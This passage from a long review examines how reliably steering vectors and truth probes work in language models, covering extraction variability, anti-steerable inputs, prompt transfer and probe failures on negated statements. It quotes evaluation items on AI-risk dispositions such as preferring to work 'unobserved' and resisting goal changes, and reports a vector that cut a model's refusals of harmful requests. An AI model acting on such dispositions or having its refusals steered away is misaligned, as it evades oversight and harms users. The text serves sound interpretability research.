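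Free text shows a similar pattern. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted an "evil" direction from the base versions of two open models, OLMo-3 7B and Apertus 8B. They extracted one vector from each of three kinds of prompt: a description of an evil character, a dialogue to continue and a story to continue. In both models, every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet steering with any of the three raised the average evil score. On OLMo-3, the score rose by 10 to 13 points from 1.6 out of 100 without steering. On Apertus, it rose by 12 to 19 points.

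However, the vectors produced different kinds of evil. On OLMo-3, the description vector led to more attacks by characters whose pride had been hurt, while the dialogue vector led to more harm in the name of an ideal and very little cruelty for pleasure. This is consistent with the three prompts picking out related but distinct concepts. Some of the disagreement may also be sampling noise, since only 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the filter for usable text, compared with 72% of the description pairs. Using a different judge model for that filter changed the vectors little, and each had a similarity of about 0.93 or higher to its earlier version.

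A supporter of the representation view can accept all this by saying that "evil" covers several concepts, each with its own direction. In that case, the name of a concept is not enough to specify a direction, so a repeat run must also use the same wording.

Some changes of wording have little effect. *From Stories to Features* presented the same stories in five formats, for example as plain text or as a chatbot's reply, and the vectors mostly agreed at 0.92 to 0.97. Each format put the same words around both stories in a pair, so the surrounding text largely cancelled out. The average also covered only tokens from the stories themselves.

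### Where the activations come from

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only the text and tokens that supplied the activations. It steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards targets such as mentioning dogs, using many emojis or refusing. A steered answer counted as a success if it showed the target and was still readable. The table gives the average success rate.

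| Text that supplies the activations | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The worst source was text that visibly shows the behaviour, with no instruction before it. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do, not what the text already contains. They tested this on tasks such as giving a word's antonym, where the behaviour ends once the answer appears. Activations from just before the answer gave far better vectors than activations from text that included it. When they removed the part along a "just before the answer" direction from the vectors built from the middle row's averages, success on Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.52 to 0.31.

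Braun and colleagues found no such advantage for any prompt format, but they steered short fixed answers at one layer, always with a vector that subtracts a negative example. Ye and colleagues scored free text, took the best result over many layers and strengths, and included methods that subtract nothing. Formats that perform equally well on multiple-choice questions may therefore differ when the model writes free text. Because Ye and colleagues picked the best setting after seeing the results, the success rates in the table are too high, but the main ranking held when they chose the settings on separate questions.

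Ye and colleagues also found that much of an activation is unrelated to the target. They compared pairs of prompts. The first might ask for answers about dogs and end in an unfinished sentence, while the second keeps only the final question and the unfinished sentence. On Gemma, the activations from such pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. Subtracting the second activation from the first before averaging raised success on Gemma to 0.86, compared with 0.60 for the usual method of subtracting a negative example. It also raised success on the other two models.

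The direction also depends on the layer it is extracted from. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares the directions of 17 concepts in 29 models at the layer where each concept begins to form and at the layer where it has formed. In 15.4% of the 493 concept-model pairs, the cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.1. A researcher who extracts a direction a few layers too early can therefore get one that is almost unrelated to the later direction.

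Even so, vectors from distant layers can have similar effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports on vectors meant to make Gemma 3 12B's written reasoning reflect what led to its answer. A vector from layer 3, trained on one set of questions, did not align with vectors from other question sets, but it worked on one of those sets.

### When a bad vector looks like an unsteerable model

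If a vector has no effect, the model may resist steering or the extraction may have failed. The blog post *Same recipe, different curves* describes a formality vector extracted from Mistral 7B. Adding or subtracting the vector barely changed the formality of the output. This result alone does not show that the model resists formality steering.

The author then repeated the extraction on random subsets, each with 70% of the 69 contrastive pairs. The resulting directions had cosine similarities of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, so the sign flipped between runs. The same test on this model gave 0.95 for sentiment, and the sentiment vector steered well. The problem was therefore specific to formality in this model, and the flat result is not evidence about whether Mistral can be steered towards formality.

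The blog's description of the failed vector as noise may not be quite right, because unrelated directions would have similarities near 0, whereas −0.81 means that two runs found nearly the same line with opposite signs. The blog used principal component analysis, which does not determine the sign of a direction. The method may have found a real source of variation in the pairs that had little to do with formality, so the sign depended on which pairs were in the subset. A mean difference does have a determined sign, although it can still be wrong.

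The author argues that more data could not fix the vector, but the reported Mistral runs used only 70% subsets. Qwen 2.5 7B's formality vector scored 0.64 with 70% subsets and 0.97 with 90% subsets. The higher score also overstates consistency, because two random 90% subsets share about 90% of their pairs. One blog post about one concept cannot show how common such failures are. Repeating the extraction takes little compute, though, and without this check a negative steering result is hard to interpret.

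### Random seeds in the extraction

The mean difference has no random step of its own, but methods that train a vector by gradient descent do. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trains vectors that make a model treat a code name as something real, for example "City 12345" as London. Five runs for the same made-up function name, with different random seeds, produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. These vectors were also very different from the one obtained by subtracting the code name's activations from those of the real concept, even though subtraction also worked well in early layers.

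When a model writes the example texts, using a new sampling seed is much like drawing new pairs, and the formula also applies. But if the researcher keeps the same questions and instructions, any bias in them remains, and the extraction will look more repeatable than it would with new prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues changed the judge, and *From Stories to Features* changed the model that wrote the texts, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the sampling seed.

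### Separately trained copies of one model

A stronger test would train the same model several times from different random starts and repeat the extraction in each copy. Few researchers can afford this. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models for research, put the cost of training from 25 random starts at about $10 million and included only one copy of each model. *PolyPythias* (2025) later added nine copies at each of five sizes, but the largest has only 410 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the smallest Llama 2.

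In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, as well as copies of a much smaller toy model. The copies did the same task, but their activation spaces differed by what looked like a random rotation. Corresponding directions in two copies therefore could not be expected to match, and mean-difference vectors had the opposite effect when McCann moved them between Pythia copies unchanged. McCann could estimate the rotation from a single batch of activations, and applying it allowed steering vectors to transfer.

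If this result holds for larger models, a low cosine similarity between copies would not be evidence of whether they represent a concept in the same way. Researchers would have to align the copies first or compare the effects of steering. The result comes from a single independent researcher, McCann, and is untested in models above 10 billion parameters.

Checkpoints from a single training run are easier to get than models trained from different random starts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors for the same traits at 17 points in OLMo-3's training. The earliest usable vectors, from 0.22% of the way through, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished chat model. But all these checkpoints share one random start, so they can't show what vectors a different start would have produced.

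No published study appears to have extracted a direction for a standard behaviour such as sycophancy from separately trained copies of a chat model with billions of parameters. It is therefore unknown whether steering would move a similar share of inputs the wrong way in each copy, or whether part of that share is due to chance in one training run.

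## Whether the effect holds from one input to the next

A vector that is the same in every extraction run may still strengthen a behaviour on one question and weaken it on the next. Early steering papers mostly reported averages over a test set, which cannot show this variation. Tan and colleagues were the first to measure the effect of steering on each input separately. Their two main models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, are old, but later work still builds on their results.

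### Forty behaviours in two models

Most of the questions came from the Model-Written Evaluations, a public collection in which a language model wrote 1,000 questions for each of more than 100 behaviours and opinions. Tan and colleagues chose three datasets at random from each category of persona, on subjects including utilitarianism, narcissism and interest in music. They added several datasets on AI risk, one on sycophancy, and TruthfulQA, for a total of 40 datasets. In a typical question, the model reads the statement "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved" and answers whether it would say this, with No listed as (A) and Yes as (B).

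For each dataset, they built the vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 50%. They steered at one fixed layer in each model and calculated the steerability slope of each test question separately. A poor result could mean that the layer was wrong for that behaviour, so they repeated the layer search on the datasets with the worst results. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. Changing the range of steering strengths also made little difference to the overall pattern.

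Slopes varied widely within every dataset. Every dataset had some inputs with negative slopes (anti-steerable inputs), and in several datasets these made up almost half of the inputs. For behaviours that were easy to steer, such as accepting a change to an equally harmless goal, most slopes lay in a single broad cluster around the median. Behaviours that were hard to steer, such as preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later, more often had two clusters, and in some datasets one cluster lay below zero.

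A vector with no connection to the behaviour would move about half of the inputs the wrong way, most of them only slightly. The share of inputs moved the wrong way counts a slope of −0.01 the same as a slope of −3, so a share of one half doesn't mean that the vector reverses the behaviour. If the slopes form two well-separated clusters, the vector has a real effect in each group, and the effects have opposite signs. An operator can discard a useless vector, but may want to keep one that works on one kind of input and backfires on another if they can tell the two kinds apart.

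### Steerability bias

In some datasets, the two kinds of input differ only in the position of the answer. Tan and colleagues grouped the test questions by whether the answer that shows the behaviour was (A) or (B) and, in the persona datasets, by whether it was Yes or No. If steering affected only the behaviour, the average slope should be about the same in every group. In many datasets the averages differed widely, and Tan and colleagues called this steerability bias.

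Researchers already knew that language models tend to favour certain letters or positions without steering. Steerability bias is a difference in how far the answer moves when the steering strength changes. Models were generally easier to steer towards Yes than towards No. The letters showed no general trend. Steering models to accept a neutral goal change worked better when that answer was labelled B, but the opposite held for a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model.

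A constructed case shows how this can make inputs anti-steerable. Suppose that each unit of steering strength moves every question 1.0 towards the behaviour, but also 1.2 towards B, whatever B stands for, and 0.6 towards Yes. The slopes are then:

| Answer that shows the behaviour | Listed as (A) | Listed as (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| No | −0.8 | 1.6 |

With equal numbers of questions in each cell, the average slope is 1.0, the same as the effect on the behaviour, so the average doesn't show that steering works backwards on a quarter of the questions. If the push towards B were 2.0 instead of 1.2, both slopes in the (A) column would be negative, and half of the questions would be anti-steerable and form a separate cluster.

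Tan and colleagues found this bias even though they had balanced the training data for both the letters and the words. The resulting vector passes through all the later layers before it affects the logits, and those layers may not turn it into equal pushes towards A and B. They didn't establish where the bias arises. Balancing the test questions as well keeps the bias from skewing the average, but it still affects individual questions.

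Calibrating the logits doesn't help either. Calibration corrects a model's bias towards one answer, for instance by adding 2 to the logit of A on every question. For a question in the bottom left cell with propensities of 0.8, 0 and −0.8 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, this correction gives 2.8, 2 and 1.2. The model now favours the intended answer at all three strengths, but each unit of steering still lowers the propensity by 0.8.

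Letter and word together explained much of the variance in slopes in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others, so there must be other causes.

### When the instructions change

An operator may extract a vector once and then use it under many different system prompts and user messages. To imitate this, Tan and colleagues added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." They put it either in the system prompt or before the user's question, and tested four changes:

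| Prompt used to extract the vector | Prompt used to test it |
|---|---|
| Standard | User message encourages the behaviour |
| Standard | User message discourages it |
| System prompt encourages it | User message discourages it |
| System prompt discourages it | User message encourages it |

In the last two rows, the extraction prompt and the test prompt give opposite instructions, though no single prompt in the examples contains both. One of the 40 pairs of instructions also looks reversed: in the dataset on believing that AI is not an existential threat, the sentence meant to encourage the belief says that AI very likely is one.

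Behaviours that steered well under the standard prompt mostly steered well under the changed ones, with rank correlations of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, so it would be just as high if every effect had halved. On average, steering was weaker under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen, and a few behaviours differed greatly from the general pattern. The variation in slopes within a dataset was harder to predict from one setting to the other, with correlations of 0.535 for Llama and 0.341 for Qwen. The changes were also mild, since the questions kept their format and came from the same datasets.

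To find out why some vectors transfer badly, Tan and colleagues divided each transferred vector's slope by the slope of a vector extracted under the test prompt. A ratio of 1 means that the two vectors work equally well. The researchers excluded cases where the second slope was below 0.25, because dividing by such small numbers mostly gives noise. The ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved differently under the extraction and test prompts, but the rank correlation was only −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, so these differences in behaviour account for about 7% and 21% of the variation in the ranking.

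Tan and colleagues see this as a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do, although they measured the gap between two prompts rather than how unusual the behaviour was. A practical response would be to extract the vector under prompts similar to those it will be used with. The directions of the vectors support this, since the more the unsteered model's answers differed between two prompts, the less similar the vectors extracted under them were (correlations of −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen). Matching prompts in this way may also help to explain why the honesty vector from Herbster and colleagues still worked when a prompt pressed the model to lie, since half of their training examples contained an instruction to deflect.

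The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in Llama and Qwen. The rank correlation between the two models' steerability was 0.769 under the standard prompt and 0.586 under the changed ones. Further tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B gave high correlations for every pair of models. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The correlations don't establish which feature of the dataset is responsible, because badly written questions would produce the same result as a behaviour that all these models represent in a complicated way. The amount of variation within each dataset was less similar between the two main models, with a correlation of 0.465.

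### The 2025 repeat

Braun and colleagues repeated the measurement on 36 of the multiple-choice datasets, again with Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 13. On about a third of the test questions, the model moved away from the intended behaviour. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

Braun gives more detail. Each range in the table covers vectors from seven prompt formats.

| Datasets | Average change in propensity | Anti-steerable inputs |
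|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | +2.12 to +3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | Positive for every format | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some formats | Around half |

A rise of 2.12 in propensity multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about eight, so steering in the top row is strong. Even there, it had the opposite of the intended effect on between one in ten and more than one in five questions. That might be acceptable for adjusting a chatbot's tone, but not for a safety measure.

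The repeat study shows that the 2024 finding did not depend on one group's code or on its way of counting anti-steerable inputs. It used the same model, layer and data source, so it is not independent evidence about other models or other kinds of question. The failures in both studies could come from bad vectors, datasets that mix several behaviours, or the multiple-choice format.

### A bad vector?

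If the failures come from bad vectors, better vectors should reduce them, as the representation view predicts. Too little data is unlikely to be the problem, because Tan and colleagues had about 400 pairs for a dataset of 1,000 questions and Braun had 250, which is enough to remove most of the sampling noise. The vectors could still contain a harmful component that averaging over more pairs would not remove.

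The best evidence for such a flaw comes from Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They picked a word whose appearance at the start of a reply signals the behaviour, and defined a loss that falls as the word becomes more probable. They computed how sharply this loss curves when the steering vector changes slightly in each direction. Along the sharpest directions, where the loss curves most, a tiny change can have a large effect that differs from input to input. They removed the part of the mean-difference vector that lay along the 15 sharpest directions. This part accounted for only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the vector's direction barely changed (cosine similarity above 0.97).

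They tested both vectors on free-form replies from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the cleaned vector did better in all 25 comparisons. The clearest gains were in refusing harmful requests. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 78% of them. The mean-difference vector, which should have strengthened refusal, lowered the rate to 36–44% depending on the layer, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%. In first-word tests, three of the four behaviours had at least one model in which the mean-difference vector had the wrong sign. In the four refusal tests where this happened, the cleaned vector still beat the reversed mean-difference vector by 23 to 38 percentage points.

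So a mean difference can be badly flawed, and removing a small part of it can repair its average effect. It is less clear how far this explains the anti-steerable inputs in the earlier studies. Azizi and colleagues built each vector from only 20 pairs, few enough for repeated runs to give noticeably different directions, and some of the harm may come from noise that 250 pairs would have averaged out. Cleaning also barely changed their results for the first word of the reply, the measure closest to a multiple-choice logit. The gains in free text are averages, so they don't show how many inputs still moved the wrong way. Their "anti-steer rate" doesn't show this either, because it counts inputs on which the intended word is less probable than its opposite after steering, even if steering brought the two closer together.

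Choosing training pairs more carefully has helped less. *Genesis Steering* (2026) selected pairs that probably resembled the model's training data. On Tülu 3 8B, this raised steerability by 0.009 to 0.014 compared with random selections of the same size, though some scores were already close to the maximum of 1. The same pairs lowered steerability on Llama 3.1 8B by 0.058 to 0.454.

Braun's comparison of prompt formats is harder to interpret. Braun concludes that better training data cannot solve the problem, but the vectors did not all fail on the same questions, so another vector may work where one fails. An operator would need to know in advance which vector suits which question. Braun also tested all seven vectors on the same prompt format. Only one of them had been extracted with that format, so the other six may have been at a disadvantage.

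### Several behaviours under one name?

Tan and colleagues suggest that some datasets may cover behaviours that the model represents separately. For example, their instruction for narcissism mentions grandiosity, pride, egotism and a lack of empathy. If a model has a different direction for each of these, the mean difference averages them. Steering with it might work well on a question about pride but barely change the answer to a question about empathy, or shift that answer the wrong way if the two directions partly oppose each other.

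This would account for the wide spread of slopes and the double clusters. It would also explain why the same datasets are problematic in different models, since their questions mix the same things. The vectors for "evil" that came from different prompts and produced different kinds of evil are a related case. Braun found that steering is less reliable when the activation differences of single pairs point in many directions. A mixture would produce this pattern, but so would a single behaviour that the model doesn't represent as a straight line.

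Neither study tested this explanation directly. A researcher could sort the questions in a badly steered dataset by content, extract a vector for each group and see whether fewer questions move the wrong way. Letters and words would have to be balanced within each group, because steerability bias alone can produce two clusters. Tan and colleagues leave methods for separating such behaviours to future work.

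If the explanation is right, improving the single vector will only help up to a point, and steering has to depend on the input. *IDEEA* (2026) calls using one direction for every input a central limitation of the usual method, and proposes choosing the direction by matching the input's activations to clusters. An improvement from such a method would be useful in practice, but it would not settle which explanation is correct, because choosing among several vectors could also compensate for a poor single vector or for a bias towards one of the letters.

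### An artefact of multiple choice?

Steerability bias is good evidence that the answer format causes some failures. When a model writes freely, it doesn't choose between A and B, so the failures that depend on the letter should disappear. A bias towards Yes might survive, since replies in ordinary conversation can also begin with "yes" or "no".

Tan and colleagues give two reasons for using multiple choice anyway. The tokens A and B consistently had the two highest logits, which suggests that the model was choosing between them. Earlier work also found that when a reply opens with one of the letters, the rest usually fits that answer. Both findings support treating the letter as the model's choice, but they don't show that a vector that changes the letter will have the same effect on a reply without an answer letter.

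Newer results suggest that steering can have a predictable average effect even when its effect on single inputs varies. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied contrastive activation addition to seven behaviours in four models. Gains on multiple-choice questions strongly predicted gains on unseen ones (rank correlation 0.945), but carried over unevenly to free text. The high correlation is compatible with the findings about single inputs because it compares average effects across behaviours, models and steering directions. An average can repeat almost exactly on new questions even if steering shifts the answers to a third of them in the wrong direction each time.

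The format cannot be the whole explanation, however. In many of the 2024 datasets, letter and word explained less than half of the variance. Steering can also work backwards without any answer letters. Qwen was writing ordinary replies when the mean-difference vector of Azizi and colleagues made it refuse fewer harmful requests, although this reversal appeared in the average effect and not only on some inputs.

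## Whether a direction carries over to open-ended text and other tasks

A steering vector extracted from multiple-choice answers may have no effect in ordinary chat, as tests of steering show. A probe trained on one kind of text may also fail to detect the concept in another, and the most detailed evidence of this comes from research on truth directions.

### From multiple choice to free text

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) applied the corrigibility vector from Panickssery and colleagues to Llama 2 7B Chat. A system prompt told the model never to let its user change it. A user then asked to make the model's tone more formal and offered two lettered answers, and the steered model authorised the change. When the researchers removed the lettered answers but kept the request, the steered model replied that it could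 not change its tone "without proper authorization". These two replies illustrate the problem but don't show how often steering that works with lettered answers fails in open-ended text.

Pres and colleagues argue that a test of steering should use open-ended text similar to that in the intended use, consider the model's probabilities as well as the text it generates, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include the unsteered model as a baseline.

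One of their examples explains the requirement about probabilities. They steered the model towards short-term rewards, offered it a new car now or a better one in a year, and had it complete "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". It wrote "latter", which made steering look like a failure, but another random draw could easily have made the same vector look successful. "Latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and the words for the sooner option added up to about 0.56. Without steering, none of the ten most likely words favoured the sooner option.

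Pres and colleagues' own measure tests how steering changes the likelihood of fixed replies. GPT-4 wrote replies to 50 open-ended prompts, with some replies matching the behaviour and others opposing it. The researchers recorded each reply's log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it) with and without steering, and rescaled the results to make behaviours comparable. A good vector should raise the log-likelihood of matching replies and lower that of opposing ones. The table gives the average changes for the hardest quarter of the replies, which are the matching replies least likely without steering and the opposing replies most likely without it.

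| Steering | Rise for matching replies | Fall for opposing replies |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, by inference-time intervention | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Less hallucination, by contrastive activation addition | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Corrigibility, by contrastive activation addition | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Short-term reward, by contrastive activation addition | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| More hallucination, by contrastive activation addition | 0.01 | 0.02 |

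Inference-time intervention, an older method that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, did best here, though a quarter of 50 prompts is only about a dozen. The short-term vector made both kinds of reply less likely, but it reduced the likelihood of the opposing replies more, so the gap between them still moved the right way, by 0.03.

These weak results seem to conflict with those of Panickssery and colleagues, who found that the same kind of vector greatly raised GPT-4's ratings of short-term preferences in the model's free text. Both results can be right, because steering may change how the model would phrase an answer, which makes any fixed reply written by GPT-4 less likely, whichever option it favours. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's replies may be unlike anything Llama 2 would write. Their measure therefore only partly meets their own first requirement, and a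 low score on it doesn't prove that steering fails in conversation.

### Writing preferences

A vector extracted from free text can also fail on a different writing task. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as using rhetorical questions or writing like a screenplay, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used general questions, for example about the benefits of exercise, to extract each vector and tune its layer and strength. They then used the vectors to steer the models as they summarised 125 documents and wrote 100 emails.

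Some preferences were hard to steer even on the original questions. Steering worked well in both models for bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal or informal tone, but badly for rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for features that affect the whole text and resemble the model's usual style. Rhyme, for example, matters mainly at the end of a line, but the vector is added throughout.

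Many vectors had weaker effects on the new tasks, more often in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and header structure transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style, one of the least successful preferences on the original questions, had a much stronger effect on the new tasks. Some of these changes may come from the scoring, because one GPT model rated the original answers from 0 to 100 and a different one rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Using the same judge and scale for both would have ruled out this explanation.

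Users usually have several preferences at once. On the original questions, adding a second vector lowered the average score for each preference by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how the researchers combined the vectors. With four vectors on the new tasks, most methods produced output that expressed the preferences weakly or not at all.

### Faithful reasoning

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* distinguishes whether steering works at all in a new setting from whether a vector extracted elsewhere works as well as one extracted in that setting. In its experiments, models answer multiple-choice questions that include a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. The paper then checks whether the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) mentions the cue.

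Steering reliably increased such mentions only in Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models. With the professor cue, the share of responses that mentioned it rose by 26 percentage points on the MMLU exam, 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles and 6 on graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the model chose the cued answer about as often as before, but the share of those choices made without mentioning the cue fell from 31% to 5%. The vector therefore seems to have made the model mention the cue more often without making it rely on the cue more.

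Where steering worked, the source of the vector mattered little. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports that a transferred vector's effect had a correlation of 0.97 with that of a vector extracted from the test dataset, but only 0.22 with its own effect on the dataset it came from. The first figure is inflated because both effects were measured on the same questions. Measuring them on separate halves of the questions lowered it to 0.75, though smaller samples also make the estimate noisier. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors from two datasets on which steering had no benefit still helped on a third.

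A weak effect in one setting therefore doesn't prove that the vector is bad. However, some of the differences between datasets may be differences between layers, because the layer was chosen separately for each dataset and cue. Those choices relied on classifiers that fitted their training data perfectly but often did poorly on new data.

The averages also hide reversals like those in the multiple-choice studies. On the science questions with the professor cue, steering made 22% of Gemma 3 12B's responses start mentioning the cue and 16% stop. Some reversals may simply come from disturbing a long piece of reasoning, since even a small change can alter the text that follows.

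### Questionnaires and risky decisions

A vector that changes how a model describes itself may leave its decisions unchanged. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) tested nine ways of extracting a risk-taking vector in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It measured behaviour in two games, turning over cards and pumping up a balloon, in which going further earns more but risks a loss. The models also answered a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks.

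The table counts the combinations of method, model and test in which steering moved the result in the intended direction, with an effect well outside the range produced by random vectors.

| Source of the vector | Game decisions moved | Questionnaire answers moved |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
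| Descriptions of risk-taking people or personality traits | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

The last row covers five of the nine methods, including one in which the model itself wrote replies as a bold, risk-seeking character. All five could appear to work on a questionnaire but fail to change behaviour. Raising the steering strength didn't help.

Vectors from instructions, which seemed to be an exception, partly encoded something simpler than risk. One instruction was to "flip as many cards as possible", so its vector could push the model towards large numbers instead. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the components associated with twelve such shortcuts, these vectors kept only 32% of their effect on decisions. Vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%, but had only 7% of their original effect on the other game.

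The researchers also combined a vector that shifted decisions with one that shifted questionnaire answers, giving the two opposite signs. The model's reported and actual risk-taking then moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of combinations, depending on the model. Asking a steered model about its attitudes is therefore a poor test of whether steering has changed its behavior. The evidence covers one trait and single decisions in two games, so it doesn't show whether reported and actual risk-taking would also diverge in longer tasks.

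### Why a truth probe can rank negated statements backwards

The results so far concern steering. A truth probe, which learns to separate true from false statements, is a test case for reading because researchers can check it on statements whose truth is known. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order.

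In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers ranked both kinds correctly.

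A score near 0 means that the probe has found something informative but its predictions are reversed. For example, it might detect whether a city and a country belong together. They do in a true plain statement but not in a true negated one, so the probe would be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one.

A small calculation shows how this can change with depth. Suppose true and false statements differ along two perpendicular directions. On the general truth direction, true statements lie at g and false ones at −g, with or without a "not". On the other direction, the order depends on the wording: true plain statements lie at q and true negated ones at −q, with false statements on the opposite side in each case. A mean difference computed from plain statements points along (g, q). It gives true plain statements a score of g² + q² and true negated ones a score of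 g² − q², while false statements get the same scores with the opposite sign. The gap between true and false negated statements, relative to the gap for plain ones, is therefore

$$\frac{g^2-q^2}{g^2+q^2}$$

When q is larger than g, the ratio is negative and the ranking is backwards. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variance related to truth lies along each direction, which gives estimates of g² and q². At layer 7, the general direction accounted for about 0.10 and the wording-dependent direction for about 0.38, so the ratio is −0.58. At layer 12, both accounted for about 0.33, so the ratio is 0 and the probe could not rank negated statements. In later layers, the general direction accounts for more of the variance than the wording-dependent one. The calculation reproduces the pattern Poulis and colleagues found, although the real directions need not be perpendicular and the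 study used trained classifiers rather than mean differences.

An earlier study examined only layer 12 and concluded that models represent truth in a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues think this result reflects a representation that is still changing at that layer.

### Are truth directions different for each task?

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They used three models of up to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between the general-knowledge datasets, but most other transfers failed. A probe trained on six datasets together also did poorly on the seventh, as did the best weighted combination of the six separate directions.

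The title of Azizian and colleagues' paper overstates how different the directions are. They call two directions nearly orthogonal (perpendicular) if their cosine similarity is below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of more than 60°. Random directions have similarities close to zero, so two probes with a similarity of 0.4 would be far more similar than expected by chance, though perhaps not similar enough for one to replace the other. Similarity predicted transfer, with a correlation of 0.59.

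When Azizian and colleagues tested probes trained on six datasets on the seventh, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average. A stricter method of setting the threshold lowered this to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers. Changing the threshold can't restore a probe's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones if that ability doesn't carry over to the new dataset.

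In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable account, arguing that failures on negation come mainly from weak models rather than weak probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. The probes beat chance on no topics in Llama 2 7B, four in each of Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. This is a weak test, since an AUROC of 0.51 would pass, but the probes clearly passed it on more topics in the stronger models.

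In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain and negated statements also transferred to question answering and beat probes trained on MMLU questions. Bao and colleagues then used one to filter the model's answers to trivia questions, keeping 80% of them and raising the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. By those figures, only about a fifth of the discarded answers were correct, but more than a third of the kept answers were still wrong.

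### Layer, task and model

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they trained and tested different things.

| | Azizian and colleagues | Bao and colleagues | Poulis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe judges | The model's own answers | Statements, then answers to questions | Statements |
| Where it reads | Three-quarters of the way through, or the last layer | One layer per model, before the midpoint | Every layer |
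| What transfers well | One general-knowledge dataset to another | Factual statements to question answering | Simple facts to negated or combined facts, from the middle layers on |
| What transfers badly | General knowledge to biology or mathematics | Plain to negated statements in weaker models | Simple facts to counting |

The studies largely agree that a direction for simple factual recall often works on other recall tasks but fails when the model has to compute something. Poulis and colleagues tested this with statements about how many cities on a list are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model therefore had usable information about the longer lists that the first probe's direction did not capture.

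Differences between layers may explain part of what Bao and colleagues attribute to capability. They read Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12 and its instruction-trained version at layer 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Success on four of six topics is plausible there. In the 70-billion-parameter models they read layer 33 of 80, where the general direction may already be stronger. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test weak and strong models at every layer. Azizian and colleagues read later layers, so reading too early can't explain the failures in their work.

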